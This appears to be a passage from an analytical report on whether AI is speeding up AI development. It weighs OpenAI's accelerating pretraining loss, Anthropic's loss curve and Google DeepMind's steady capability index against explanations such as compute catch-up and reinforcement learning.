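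This check could be wrong about the return to research. Davidson thinks recent progress shows that research effort yields somewhat more than he had believed, unless hiring or experimental compute also sped up. For the loop to sustain itself, the return would have to be almost 2 if effort grew as much as labour, and almost 4 if labour is half of effort. Both values are within Forethought's range for a developer that has automated all its research, though the second is at the very top.

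### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, reports how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, before any reinforcement learning. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the data for METR with Tom Cunningham in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Their analysis covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training.

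Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the loss, which fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR has since said the ratio could be anywhere from four to ten, depending on the fit.

OpenAI did not present this as the work of automated researchers. Its post described an avalanche of AI-made advances in pretraining as a future event, conceivably as soon as 2027. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation, pointing out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. The break in the trend coincides with a model known as Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company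 may have fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of improvements made by people, and then caught up by using compute it had not been putting into pretraining.

The table roughly estimates how much compute could explain. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments with modern transformers, the part of the loss above its floor was proportional to training compute raised to the power −0.093. The estimate depends on how far above the floor OpenAI's models were in February 2026, so the table uses three possible values.

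| Loss above the floor in February 2026 (assumed) | Growth in effective compute over four years at the old rate | Growth over nine months at the new rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.5 times | 3.8 times |
| 0.5 | 5.7 times | 18 times |
| 0.3 | 16 times | 200 times |

If training compute normally grows four- to fivefold a year, a developer catching up on two missed years of growth would enlarge its training runs 16- to 25-fold. That would explain all of the recent fall in the first two rows. In the last row it would explain a little over half, measured in logarithms, with a further gain of about 8- to 13-fold coming from better algorithms and data. The exponent comes from very small models trained on other text, so these figures show only that compute could account for anything from about half to all of the fall. Determining the actual share would require each model's training compute as well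 as its loss.

The old trend, in the middle column, implies that OpenAI's effective compute grew at most 16-fold over four years, while the industry's largest training runs grew more than a hundredfold. The ratio of seven is therefore large partly because earlier progress was so slow. Training on more code would also lower the loss on this test without making models better at everything else.

Techkoll reports that two other measures, ECI and METR's own capability index, show no break at the corresponding time. METR's researchers have proposed that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, for instance to reason before answering. Progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly moves, and the balance between the two kinds of progress may have shifted at OpenAI. This is a hypothesis from a research note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its reports.

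Anthropic published its loss curve on 4 December. The curve also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, and it had not flattened beforehand. METR warns against comparing the two curves directly because the companies used different test data. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which presents Anthropic's curve, stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. According to Techkoll, Kaplan adds that large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains in capability and almost no change in loss.

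If so, a late switch to large-scale reinforcement learning cannot fully explain the acceleration at Anthropic, because it would not have changed the loss curve. Pretraining must also have improved, possibly through better algorithms found with AI's help, better data, or the larger models of the Mythos class.

### No speed-up at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

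Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, gave a different emphasis in an interview a few weeks later. According to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026), he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. AI can do much of the work behind each gain while the pace of progress stays the same, if ideas are getting harder to find or if the supply of chips limits progress. Kavukcuoglu was also speaking later, and about faster releases, which do not necessarily mean that capabilities are improving faster. But the interview included no measurement like the one the company had published in October, so it is weak evidence that the steady trend has ended.

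DeepMind's adoption of AI for coding resembles Anthropic's, but its reported result is very different. If AI-written code were enough to double the pace of progress, DeepMind's index should have bent upwards too.

### Why the three pictures differ

Some of the difference may be real, since Anthropic may have better agents for its own research or staff who use them more effectively. Comparing how much human steering each company's agents need could help test this, but a share of code changes at one company and a self-reported uplift at another do not measure the same thing.

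The companies also measured different things. AECI covers the finished model on well-specified tasks, so it reflects gains from reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better tuning for benchmarks. OpenAI's record covers only pretraining, and only on code. DeepMind uses its own index, and a trend that is straight on one scale can curve on another. A company could therefore show a sharp break on one of these measures and none on the others, as OpenAI already does.

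Every ratio also depends on its starting period. Anthropic's earlier trend dates mostly from before its break in late 2025, while OpenAI's old loss trend includes two years when OpenAI had trouble scaling up. A company that had improved steadily would show a smaller acceleration even if it were now improving just as fast.

Sources also disagree about what caused the gains. DeepMind credited an unusually good model to compute and investment. METR credited most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, and Tadepalli would give much of that credit to chips. If better agents lead a company to run more experiments, and those experiments lead to a better model, all three accounts could describe the same events.

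More years of such data would do little to separate the effect of labour from that of experimental compute, as with the longer record of algorithmic progress. To separate them, a developer would have to hold its experimental compute steady for several months while its agents improved, then publish what happened to the rate of progress. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have strong commercial reasons to keep adding chips instead.
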